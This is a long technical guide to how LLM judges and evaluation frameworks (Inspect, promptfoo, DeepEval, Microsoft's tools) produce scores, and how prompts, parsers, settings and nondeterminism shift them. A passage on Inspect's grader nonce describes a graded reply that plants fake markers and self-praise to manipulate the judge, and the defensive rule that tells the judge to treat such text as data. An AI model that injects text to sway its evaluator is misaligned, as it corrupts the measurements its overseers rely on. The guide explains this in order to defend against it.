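# How to make the scores of LLM judges and evaluation frameworks trustworthy

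## What an LLM judge is and what its score depends on

An LLM judge is a language model that grades the output of another AI system. A developer describes what a good output looks like, and a program sends the judge this description along with the output to be graded. The judge returns a verdict: pass or fail, a score out of ten, or a choice between two candidates. Evaluation frameworks, the software packages that run such tests, repeat this for hundreds or thousands of outputs and average the verdicts. Teams use the average to compare versions of a product and decide whether to release a new one.

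Teams use LLM judges because older methods work poorly on open-ended text. If a test asks for the capital of France, a few lines of code can check for the string "Paris". No single string can identify a helpful reply to an annoyed customer, because thousands of different wordings would do. Metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer have the same problem. People can grade this kind of text, but they are slow and cost money, and a team that changes its system every week would need them every week.

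Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the first systematic case for using LLMs as judges. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. When both judges picked a winner rather than a tie, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the people on 85% of votes, and the people agreed with each other on 81%. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%.

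People still quote that result for judges and tasks it never covered. The 85% is for the 2023 version of GPT-4 grading chat answers for general helpfulness, and Zheng and colleagues noted that they had largely neglected safety. Within the study, agreement ranged from 70% when the two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better, so the 85% depends partly on which chatbots were compared. Few researchers test their own judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies with an LLM judge explicitly checked it against human judgement.

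### Three forms of judging

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees one question and two answers and picks the better answer or declares a tie. This suits a team checking whether a new version of a system beats the old one. But it doesn't measure how good either answer is, and the better one may still be wrong. The number of pairs to compare also grows with the square of the number of systems.

In single-answer grading, the judge gives each output its own score or a pass or fail, which is necessary for calculating a pass rate. Zheng and colleagues expected these scores to vary more than pairwise results when the judge model changes, because the judge has no second answer to compare with the first.

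Reference-guided grading adds a correct answer to the judge's prompt. This can help a lot when the judge would otherwise have to work out the answer itself. In one test, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt also contained a solution it had produced beforehand.

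Current models do this kind of matching well. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten recent models 600 answers to very hard exam questions, each with the verified solution beside it. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. This figure is probably slightly too high, because for most items the verdict counted as right was the one that at least 90% of the 60 combinations had returned.

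### An invented example

A shop runs a support assistant that answers customers' questions about returns. The team collects 1,000 of its replies and asks an LLM judge, yes or no, whether each one agrees with the returns policy. The judge's prompt includes the policy text, so this is single-answer grading with a reference. The judge passes 840 replies, and the team's dashboard shows 84%. This is a raw pass rate, the share of outputs the judge passes, uncorrected for the judge's errors.

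In one of the 1,000, a customer has opened a pair of headphones and wants to return them after three weeks. The policy allows returns within 30 days but excludes opened headphones. The assistant replies that three weeks is within the limit and promises a full refund. Any competent person at the shop would fail this reply.

### One reply through the pipeline

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, describe a benchmark score as the end product of nested stages: dataset, prompt, inference, extraction and scoring, aggregation. Their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks mostly concerns the pipeline around the tested model. An LLM judge puts a second, smaller pipeline inside the scoring stage, with a prompt, an inference step and an extraction step of its own. For the shop:

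`verdict = parser(judge model(judge prompt(test item, reply)))`

The number on the dashboard can move at every one of these steps while the assistant stays exactly as it was.

The score depends first on the test item, which here is the customer's message and the policy that applies to it. If the dataset still holds last year's policy, which didn't cover opened headphones, the bad reply counts as good. The policy can also be missing. In Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute, the grading criterion comes from a field in the dataset. UK AISI's *Model Grading* explains that if nobody has filled in that field, its slot in the judge prompt stays empty.

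The score also depends on what the pipeline captured of the system's output. Berriche and colleagues found a benchmark that capped answers at five tokens (word fragments), but the provider of GPT-5.4 accepted no cap below 16, so every request failed. The scoring code counted stray letters in the error messages as answers and gave the model 0.3%. With the cap at 16, the same model scored 81.4%. A milder version at the shop would be a length limit that cuts off the sentence in which the assistant mentions opened goods.

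The framework then builds the judge prompt, which is the full text sent to the judge. It contains the framework's own template, the written grading criteria (the rubric), and the inserted message, policy and reply. The wording of this prompt can change the scores considerably. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one judge model grade six models' replies to 400 harmful requests under 12 prompts that shared a single definition of harm. The measured share of harmful replies from one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Prompts that differed only in surface phrasing still produced gaps of up to 20.1 points. The range was only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1's replies, and it varied by type of request, from zero for harassment to 39.6 points for copyright. Phrasing seems to matter most where the replies are debatable. Whether a reply agrees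 with the returns policy is a narrower question than whether it is harmful, so the shop can hope for less variation, but it would have to test that.

Changing the judge model can change the score even if the new judge is no less accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are undeserved passes. On questions where nearly all of their judge set-ups agreed, leniency ranged from 0% for three of the models to 100% for another. A judge that is right 96.5% of the time gets 35 of the shop's 1,000 replies wrong. The raw pass rate is 3.5 points too high if all 35 errors are undeserved passes, and 3.5 points too low if all are undeserved fails, so two equally accurate judges could differ by seven points on the same replies. A team may also be using a judge it didn't choose, because Inspect's built-in grader defaults to the model under evaluation when no judge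 is specified.

The judge's raw reply is ordinary text, often some reasoning followed by a grade, and it can differ from one call to the next. Teams usually try to prevent this by fixing the model version and setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, did both with four judges and graded everything ten times. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts still changed, depending on the judge and the benchmark. A judge may also return no verdict because the provider blocks the request. *JudgeSense* (2026) counts such refusals separately from malformed replies, because rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can affect whether the judge answers.

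A parser, a short piece of code, then has to find the verdict in that text. Inspect's parser looks for the last "GRADE: C" (correct) or "GRADE: I" (incorrect). A small mistake in the parser can make the scores badly wrong. An appendix to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a parser that searched for the word CORRECT first. Since INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the parser counted every fail as a pass, and a very small model appeared to answer 100% of trivia questions correctly. The researchers noticed the mistake only because that result was impossible. A plausible score, such as the shop's 84%, would not have made anyone suspicious.

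A parse failure occurs when the parser finds no verdict in the judge's reply. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, which asked for the verdict in free text, about 24% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to parse. The score also depends on how the code handles these failures. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) let pairs of judges debate their verdicts and saw accuracy rise by as much as 32 points. But their code had counted any unparseable first verdict as a vote for answer A and had not kept the raw replies, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from debate. They lacked a trace, which is the stored record of one item, with the input, the output, the judge prompt as sent, the raw judge reply and the parsed verdict.

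An average score depends on whether the denominator includes outputs that couldn't be parsed. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, one model gave only two parseable answers out of 1,000, both correct. It scored 100% because the benchmark divided by parseable answers, and would have scored 0.2% if the benchmark had divided by all 1,000. Less extreme cases can still change a decision. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) evaluates a system that answers questions about medicines, and reports that the system's best mode changes when unparseable verdicts count as "No" instead of being dropped. Suppose 50 of the shop's 160 replies without a pass were parse failures. Counting them as fails leaves the pass rate at 84%. Inspect would leave them out, which would raise the rate to 88.4% (840 out of 950).

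An average can also hide worse performance by the assistant or the judge on a slice, a named subset of the test items such as one language or one type of request. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that how often judges produced unusable output varied with the language and the prompting strategy.

The last factor is the threshold. A release gate is a rule that blocks or allows a new version according to its evaluation results. If the shop's gate were 85%, the treatment of those 50 parse failures would alone determine whether the new version passed. Small changes in score can also alter rankings. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran one judge three times, with nothing changed, on the same answers to Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, ranked 11th of 28, then 7th, then 11th again.

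### Repeatability and validity

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same verdict each time it judges the same item, and valid if it gives the verdict a competent human would give. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A stable average score does not establish even repeatability, because individual verdicts can change without changing the average.

In Yorke's three runs, the overall score stayed within about a point. But between each pair of runs, an average of 21.2% of the 500 prompts switched between win, loss and tie. From the first run to the second, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes almost cancelled. Yorke had picked two models of nearly equal strength, which makes close calls common, and verdicts on a clear-cut criterion like the shop's should change less often. Still, a judge can be consistent enough to compare two systems even when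 its verdicts on individual replies are too inconsistent to rely on.

Repeatability is also the easier property to obtain. When Yorke changed the prompt to request only a verdict, without reasoning, and removed several other instructions, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun, but 41.6% differed from those under the original prompt. Yorke had no human labels to show which prompt gave more accurate verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that, of the judges tested for consistency, the one with the most repeatable verdicts was also the most biased by an answer's position on the page.

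Only a comparison with people's judgments can establish a judge's validity, and the result applies only to the task tested. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched the human verdict on 83% of MT-Bench comparisons but only 67% of the items in JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness. They also point out that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement, because kappa corrects for agreement by chance. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a position paper that applies measurement theory from the social sciences, argues that the field may have adopted LLM judges before anyone had properly tested their validity or reliability. That seems to describe practice accurately, though the good results with reference answers suggest that judges are well suited to some narrow tasks, and the shop's question may be one of them.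 To find out, the team needs a gold set, which consists of items that people have labelled and the judge has also graded, so that it can measure the judge's errors.

### What "84%" would have to come with

A score of 84% alone gives a manager at the shop little basis for deciding whether the assistant may go on answering customers. The manager also needs the exact prompt sent to the judge and the judge's model version and settings, because without them nobody can reproduce the score or compare it with next month's. The score should also be reported with the number of parse failures, the rule for handling them, and the share of verdicts that changed when the team ran the judge a second time.

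The team would also have to show how often the judge passed replies that people failed, and how often it failed replies that people passed. From those two error rates, the team can estimate the share of replies people would pass, with a range, and the estimate may be well above or below 84%. The manager should ask for separate pass rates for questions about opened goods and simple questions about deadlines. Somebody should also have read the 160 replies that did not pass, since a false promise of a refund and a harmless mistake about opening hours each count as one fail.

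## Reading the judge prompt and deciding whether to write your own

The prompt is first on the manager's list because everything else depends on which question the judge answered. A dashboard shows only a metric's name, such as "accuracy" or "relevance", which can stand for many different questions. The person who picked the metric from a menu may never have read the question the judge received.

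### Finding the prompt the judge received

A framework's source code contains only the prompt template, which shows what the developers wanted the judge to do. The framework fills in the template for each item, and only the filled-in prompt shows whether the judge received the returns policy and the complete reply, and whether a forgotten setting replaced the rubric.

A team can find the judge prompt in the trace of a single item. The open-source tool promptfoo stores the text of each judge prompt in the metadata field `renderedGradingPrompt`, according to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*. Inspect's logs record model calls, including the judge's. If a framework doesn't store the judge prompt, the team can route the judge's requests through a small local program that saves each one before passing it on.

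A handful of prompts is enough, as long as the team reads them in full and includes a long conversation, because frameworks may shorten long inputs. Microsoft's *Grader*, the manual page for the LLM judge in a framework for testing AI agents, says that the judge gets only the beginning and end of long records of an agent's actions. If the agent broke a rule in the middle, the judge can't detect it.

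### Inspect's built-in grader

The template for `model_graded_qa()`, Inspect's general-purpose judge, has five variables: `{question}` (the original input), `{answer}` (the tested system's output), `{criterion}` (the grading criterion), `{instructions}` (the rules for stating a grade) and `{grader_nonce}` (a random code). A template can also use the test item's metadata, so the shop could keep the relevant policy text there.

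By default, `{question}` contains only the original input, not the rest of the conversation. Suppose a customer asks about returning headphones, the assistant asks when they arrived, and the customer then mentions having opened the box. The judge would receive only the first question and the last reply, so it could not determine that the exclusion for opened headphones applies. Setting `include_history=True` adds the conversation.

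The default template makes a missing criterion (an empty `target` field in the dataset) easy to overlook. An earlier version, which *scorer model* reproduces from an R port of Inspect, places the question "Does the submission meet the criterion?" after the data. If the criterion is blank, a judge will probably answer anyway, using its own idea of a good reply, and the score will look normal.

When test items have no individual correct answer, UK AISI advises writing the rule into the template and leaving out `{criterion}`. The documentation gives the example of a judge for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The template opens by asking whether the response reinforces the user's belief, so "yes" means fail, and a later sentence explains that CORRECT means the response did not reinforce it. A team could easily get the verdict backwards with this wording, so it is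 safer to ask a question to which "yes" means pass.

Inspect's parser takes the last "GRADE: C" or "GRADE: I" because an earlier one may belong to the judge's reasoning or come from the text under evaluation. If an assistant wrote "GRADE: C" in its reply and the judge quoted it while reasoning, a parser that took the first grade would count a pass. A team that changes the instructions to ask for PASS or FAIL must also change the search pattern, or the parser will find no verdicts. Setting `partial_credit=True` adds a middle grade worth 0.5, so the average is no longer a pass rate.

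The random code protects against text that imitates the template. Each part of the prompt sits between markers such as BEGIN SUBMISSION and END SUBMISSION, and every marker includes an eight-character code that Inspect generates anew for each grading request. The template instructs the judge to treat any marker without the code as part of the text, and to treat the text as data rather than instructions. If a reply contains a fake end marker followed by praise for the reply, that marker can't include the right code because the assistant wrote it before the code existed. A persuasive reply could still influence the judge, but the judge would be less likely to mistake it for the framework's own text.

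Because this protection makes every prompt different, a cache can't reuse earlier verdicts, and regrading a stored log may not reproduce the old grades exactly. Custom templates get the protection only if they include `{grader_nonce}` in their markers. The sycophancy example uses an older style of marker without it, for which Inspect has what UK AISI calls "only a partial defense". A team that copies the example should add `{grader_nonce}` to the markers.

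### How other frameworks differ

Most frameworks let users read and replace at least part of the judge prompt, but they differ in how much of it they leave the user to write. OpenAI's *Graders* describes judges for which the user writes all the input messages. DeepEval, an open-source Python package, supplies default templates that users can override.

| Framework | Where to read the prompt | What the user can replace | What the judge returns |
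|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect (UK AISI) | Template in the source code, filled-in prompt in the log | Template, instructions and search pattern | Reasoning, then a grade letter |
| Promptfoo | Filled-in prompt in each verdict's metadata | Whole prompt, with `rubricPrompt` | JSON with a reason, a score and a pass field |
| DeepEval | Templates in the source code | Templates, step by step | Material for a score from 0 to 1 |
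| OpenAI | The user's own configuration | Everything, since the user writes it | One of the user's labels, or a number in a set range |
| Microsoft | Default rubric in the manual, system prompt only in outline | The rubric | A score for each criterion, through a tool call |

Metrics with the same name can measure different things. Promptfoo and DeepEval both have a metric for answer relevance. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* explains that in its version, a text model writes questions that the answer would fit. The metric then measures how close these are to the customer's real question, using an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning. DeepEval splits the answer into statements and has a judge decide which are relevant. The two scores are not comparable, and neither metric checks whether the answer is true. The promise of a refund for the opened headphones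 would probably score well on both because it is relevant to the customer's question.

The name "factuality" is also easy to misread. In promptfoo it means consistency with a reference statement. The judge picks one of five letters to classify the answer as a subset of the reference, a superset, identical, contradictory or irrelevant. A reply that gives the 30-day limit but omits the exception for opened headphones could count as a subset of the policy. Before using this metric, the shop would have to find out which letters count as a pass.

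With some metrics, a model writes part of the judge prompt. G-Eval, which both promptfoo and DeepEval offer, grades against criteria the user writes. In DeepEval, a model first expands those criteria into evaluation steps, which the judge then uses to grade. The team has to read these steps as well as its own criteria, because an extra step about politeness, for example, would change what the score means.

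The rule that turns the judge's answer into a pass or fail matters as much as the question the judge is asked. In promptfoo, the judge returns a score and a pass field, and only the pass field counts unless the user sets a threshold, so a result with a score of 0 and "pass: true" passes. If the judge leaves out the pass field, any score above zero passes, so a reply with 10% partial credit counts the same as a perfect one. One sample prompt in the documentation tells the judge to "always pass the test" and report only a score. This is useful for someone who wants the score, but anyone who copied the prompt and looked at the pass rate would see 100%.

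Microsoft uses a scale from 1 to 5 by default and converts the score to a range from 0 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.5. According to the manual, 0.5 corresponds to about 3 out of 5, but its sample output converts 4.2 to 0.84, which is 4.2 divided by 5 and would put the pass mark at 2.5. Users would have to test which conversion applies, because a score of 2.8 would pass with a mark of 2.5 but fail with a mark of 3.

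Frameworks also differ in how they score judge replies that they can't parse. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect counts an answer as incorrect if the tested model doesn't give it in the required format, but leaves the item out of the average if the judge's verdict is unreadable. Promptfoo counts an unreadable verdict as a failed test. In Microsoft's framework, a judge call that still fails after two retries scores 0. The shop's 50 hypothetical parse failures would therefore count against the assistant in promptfoo but not in Inspect.

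Some self-hosted judges return their reasoning together with the answer, which creates another parsing problem. Promptfoo warns that a metric may then read a draft verdict from the reasoning, and that the metric for choosing the best of several outputs may mistake a stray number for the winner's position in the list. Setting `showThinking: false` keeps the reasoning out of the text that the metric parses.

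All of this can change with an update. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists Inspect version 0.3.253 on 8 August and 0.3.287 on 31 October. Before a version released on 16 August, if the judge's last grade was a letter that the instructions didn't offer, Inspect searched further back and scored a grade from the reasoning. It now leaves the item unscored. According to the release note, grading old logs again may change both the scores and the number of scored items. Until a version released on 2 September, Inspect also treated the malformed verdict "GRADE: CI" as correct.

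A framework's judge prompt can also change between versions. According to the release notes on CRAN, the archive of R packages, the R port's `model_graded_qa()` now asks the judge to be brief, because judges tended to "talk themselves out of" reasonable scores. The function has the same name in R and in Python, but the prompts differ. The record of every score should therefore include the framework's version as well as the judge model's.

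### Built-in grader, custom prompt or code check

Code is the better choice for any question that a few lines of it can decide. The shop can use it to check whether a reply links to the returns form, or whether the assistant opened a return for the right order number. Code takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time. It fails when the verdict depends on what a reply means. A search for "30 days" would reject a correct reply that says "until 14 March", and would accept one that wrongly says opened headphones can be returned within 30 days.

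Code checks need testing as well. In February 2026 OpenAI said that many of the tests it had audited in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Much simpler checks also fail, and UK AISI lists several fixes to Inspect's own checks from late summer and autumn 2026. The exact-match check had accepted "world hello" for "hello world". The number check had failed to recognise an amount with a backslash before the dollar sign, and could match a different number in the text instead. The multiple-choice check had marked a correct letter wrong if the model put it in bold. Although many people use these checks, the errors lasted until someone compared verdicts with outputs. Before trusting a code check, a team should run it on answers it knows to be right, in several wordings, and read a sample of what it rejects.

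A built-in judge is a good choice when it measures what the team wants to measure, most clearly when the task is to compare an answer with a reference. The framework's developers have also dealt with problems that a newcomer would probably miss, such as fake markers and grades quoted in the reasoning. A custom judge is necessary when the criterion is specific to the product, or when the built-in rubric includes things the team doesn't want to measure. Microsoft's default rubric, for example, covers task completion, correctness and quality, so a reply with a false refund promise could regain points for being clear and well organised.

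A team can usually keep part of a framework's judge and write the rest. The shop could keep Inspect's template, markers and parser, and write only the criterion. That seems best here, because the team knows about returns, not parsing. A team that needs a whole prompt can start from a published one. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* has examples for grading single answers and for comparing pairs of answers.

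Code and judges can also be combined. Inspect's `cascade()` function runs several graders in order and stops at the first one that settles an item, so the judge grades only the items that code could not settle. OpenAI has a grader that combines the results of other graders with a formula, which you can at least inspect.

### Rewriting a vague criterion

Suppose the shop's first draft of the criterion was "Is the reply helpful and accurate?" Two careful people could disagree about half the replies under that rule without either making a mistake. A testable version might read:

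> Pass the reply if everything it tells this customer about returns agrees with the returns policy below. Fail it if any statement about returns contradicts the policy, or if it leaves out an exception that applies to this customer. If the reply only asks for missing information, pass it. Ignore tone, length and spelling.

The new version drops "helpful" because the old one required a single verdict on two questions, which left no correct verdict for a friendly reply with the wrong deadline. If the shop also cares about helpfulness, it can ask the judge separately whether the reply tells the customer if the item can be returned.

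"Accurate" now means that the answer agrees with the policy, which the judge can read. Without the policy, the judge would have to rely on what shops usually allow, and many shops do take back opened headphones. The policy given to the judge has to be the version that applied when the customer wrote.

The words "everything" and "any" make clear how to grade a reply that is mostly right. A judge using the old wording might pass a reply with four true sentences and one false promise. The new wording requires the judge to fail that reply, which is what the shop wants because the customer will act on the promise.

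The clause about exceptions covers replies that are true but misleading. "You can return items within 30 days" doesn't contradict the policy, but it is the wrong answer for a customer who has just mentioned opening the headphones. The words "this customer" matter because without them a judge might fail every reply that doesn't list every exception.

The sentence about missing information covers a case that would otherwise get inconsistent verdicts. It also creates a loophole, because an assistant that only asked questions would score 100%. The separate question about helpfulness closes this loophole. A third label for replies that make no claim about returns would also close it, but would complicate the pass rate.

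The last sentence is an instruction to the judge to ignore qualities that might otherwise affect its verdict. The instruction may not fully work, so the team has to test whether long or polite replies still get better verdicts.

If the shop writes its own output format, it should ask for a short explanation followed by a final line with PASS or FAIL, since neither word contains the other. The team can try the criterion on a few awkward replies before running it on all 1,000. It will probably have to revise the wording again once people start labelling.

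### Evidence on rubric design

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, is the most direct test of whether adding detail to a criterion, splitting it into parts or letting software optimise the prompt improves it. The paper compared five ways of prompting a judge. The simplest used a single rubric, often the one the human experts had used, in one call. In criteria decomposition, a model split the rubric into weighted subcriteria, and software tuned the weights on artificial examples. In the list-of-items method, the judge made a separate yes-or-no decision on each required element. In metaprompting, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail. In the fifth method, a program called DSPy searched for a better prompt, again using artificial examples.

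Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic graded school essays, written answers about biology, records of an agent ordering DNA, and replies to harmful requests. The error is the average distance from the experts' scores as a share of the scale, so an error of 0.10 on a scale from 1 to 6 is half a point. On the replies to harmful requests, the models' errors ranged from 0.098 to 0.146 with the single rubric and from 0.196 to 0.387 with decomposition. The gap was smaller on the essays, where errors ranged from 0.119 to 0.136 with the single rubric and from 0.136 to 0.180 with decomposition. Decomposition had the larger error in all ten comparisons.

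The list-of-items method did better in one setting, the biology questions, which had up to 22 required elements each. It reduced the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.263 to 0.155 and also helped the two small OpenAI models, but it slightly increased the error of the two larger ones. There were only 48 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. On the DNA task, the method was worse for all five models.

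The study's headline result is that the single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. This figure mostly measures the benefit of a better model rather than a simple prompt, because the comparison is with weaker judge models that also used a single rubric. The evidence about prompts is in the comparisons within each model.

Some of those comparisons look odd. On the DNA task, four models with the DSPy prompt all had an error of exactly 0.188. On the harmful requests, four models with the metaprompted rubric had errors of 0.436 or 0.437. Different models rarely make errors of the same size, so the rewritten prompts may have led them all to give nearly every item the same score. If so, these results reflect a few broken prompts that a team could have repaired after reading the judge's replies. Dev and colleagues suggest that the optimised prompts fitted the artificial examples too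 closely. They also tested no reasoning models, which may cope better with long rubrics. The results still support starting with one clear rubric and adding structure only if it improves agreement with people on the team's own data.

The shop's rewrite is compatible with this. It separates helpfulness from policy agreement because they are different questions with different uses, but it doesn't split policy agreement into weighted parts and add them up.

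A detailed rubric is also of little use if the judge's verdict doesn't follow from it. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict in the same reply. The researchers then tried to predict each judge's overall verdict from its own five scores, using a linear formula and one that allowed for interactions between the scores. For GPT-4o mini, the scores left 26% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, they left 71% unexplained with reasoning switched on and up to 90% without. Scores on supposedly separate criteria also had correlations above 0.93 for most pairs.

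These numbers probably overstate the problem. The prompt asked judges to consider how much each criterion should matter for the question, so a judge that gave correctness more weight in a maths problem than in a poem was following instructions. A formula with fixed weights would count some of that variation as unexplained. The judges are also old by now. Even so, a reader couldn't tell how a judge got from the five scores to its verdict. In a small example from Microsoft's sample output, scores of 5, 4 and 4 appear with an overall score of 4.2, although their average is 4.33.

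The remedy is to have code make the final decision instead of the judge. If the shop wants separate verdicts on contradictions and missing exceptions, the judge can return both, and one line of code can pass the reply only if the judge found neither problem. This applies the same rule to every reply. The separate verdicts may still influence each other, so the team would have to check each against human labels.

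The remaining choice is the scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that 12 graduate students and six models gave the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. It measures agreement between the average human score and the average model score with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

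The advantage of 0–5 over 0–100 is small for a sample of 150 items. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench questions, and 0–100 did best on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The task mattered far more than the scale. With the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 on sentence similarity and 0.517 on MT-Bench. The same judge's scores on different scales agreed least on open-ended tasks. That agreement averaged 0.958 for moral choices and 0.740 for MT-Bench, so scores from two scales are not interchangeable even after conversion.

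Li and colleagues did not test a pass-or-fail scale, but they cite earlier research in which human raters were more consistent on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones. A binary verdict also hides the difference between a borderline reply and a terrible one. The shop's team still has a practical reason to use one, because it needs a pass rate. With a 0–5 scale, the team would have to decide which score counts as a pass, whereas the rewritten criterion already defines a pass in words.

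## Fixing and recording the judge's settings

Even after the shop settles the wording of its criterion, the pass rate on the same replies can change from week to week because another part of the set-up has changed. The judge configuration is everything that can change a verdict while the graded output stays the same. It includes the model version, temperature, seed, reasoning effort, token limit, prompt version, framework version, parser, retries, caches and the rule for failed calls. Teams can hold most of these constant, but frameworks fill in any settings a team leaves out, often without reporting the values used.

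### Which model is the judge

Inspect grades with the model named in the grader's `model` argument. If none is named, it uses the model assigned to the role "grader", and if that role is unassigned too, it uses the model under evaluation. If a shop forgets to name a judge, the assistant's own model grades all 1,000 replies, and the run finishes normally. When the team later puts a new model behind the assistant, the judge changes too, and nobody can tell which change affected the score. According to UK AISI, setting `ModelRole("grader", required=True)` makes Inspect stop with an error instead of falling back to the model under evaluation.

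Promptfoo chooses a default judge based on the credentials it finds on the computer. Its listed defaults are `gpt-5` for an OpenAI key, `claude-sonnet-5` for an Anthropic key and `gemini-2.5-pro` for a Google key. Two colleagues with different keys can therefore run the same file on the same replies and get verdicts from different judges.

Naming a judge once may not be enough, because specific settings override general ones. In promptfoo, a short `provider` line on one test replaces the whole default judge, including any temperature set for it. In Vally, Microsoft's framework for testing agents, the default judge is `claude-sonnet-4.6`. The command-line flag `--judge-model` overrides the judge in the file's general settings, but not a judge named for an individual grader, so using the flag to try another judge may change only some of the verdicts. Users can check the trace to see which model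 answered.

### Aliases and fixed versions

An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a different model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of `chat-latest` on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. A team that had used this name for its judge since 5 May would have had four different judges by 6 August without editing any files.

A snapshot is a model version that stays the same. Older Anthropic model names include a date only if they refer to a snapshot, so `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for that model's latest snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that names have had no date since the 4.6 generation, but that each one still refers to a single snapshot. So `claude-sonnet-4-6` is fixed, while OpenAI's `gpt-5.6`, which also has no date, is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* recommends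 snapshots for consistent behaviour, but the only name it lists is `gpt-6-astra`. Because the date is no longer a reliable guide, a team has to look up what the provider promises for each name.

It also helps to log the model version that the provider returns with each reply. In the main experiment, Ayyagari called the judges by alias, but the version the server reported for each judge did not change.

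A snapshot fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but not the software around them. Anthropic says its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the model name stays the same. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing the software that runs it, and in March it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images. These changes may not have affected any text verdicts, but users couldn't keep the old set-up. Providers also retire snapshots, so every team with a hosted judge will eventually have to replace it.

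Fallbacks can change the judge for individual items. When Claude Fable 5.1's safety classifiers decline a request, developers can have another model answer it, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. In a judge, this means a second model grades the most sensitive items. The team should turn fallbacks off and count the refusals.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same verdict

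A language model generates its reply one token at a time, scoring every possible next token. At temperature 1, the software picks a token at random according to the probabilities these scores imply. At temperature 0, it always picks the highest-scoring token. Inspect leaves the temperature to the provider unless the team sets it, which often means 1.0 and no seed. Promptfoo's built-in OpenAI judge uses 0, so a team that moves its tests from one framework to the other may change the temperature without noticing.

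Replies still vary at temperature 0 because of rounding. The scores come from adding up long lists of numbers, and computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

The order changes because providers process many customers' requests together in batches. As *LLM-42* (2026) describes, the code that runs on the graphics chips divides up the additions differently depending on the batch size. The shop's judge prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores at a busy time than at a quiet one. This usually has no effect. But if two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out, and everything the model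 writes afterwards builds on that token. With a borderline reply, the judge's explanation might begin "The reply correctly" in one run and "The reply omits" in another, and the grade would probably differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) demonstrated the effect. The AI company gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the code so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same.

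The variation came from the changing batches, although it is commonly blamed on the many cores of a graphics chip finishing in a random order. Repeating one multiplication of large tables of numbers 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result each time. A team that runs its own server can remove the variation with the rewritten code, but the work takes longer. In a test with a smaller model, the best version of that code took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

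Caching can cause the same problem as batching. Providers often store the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, as many judge prompts do because they share a long rubric. Reusing stored calculations changes how many tokens the model processes at once, which can also change the order of additions. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this kind of caching with every request sent alone, which rules out any influence from other customers. In May 2026 OpenAI changed its default for many customers from keeping these calculations in memory to keeping them for 24 hours, so this setting can change without any action by the team.

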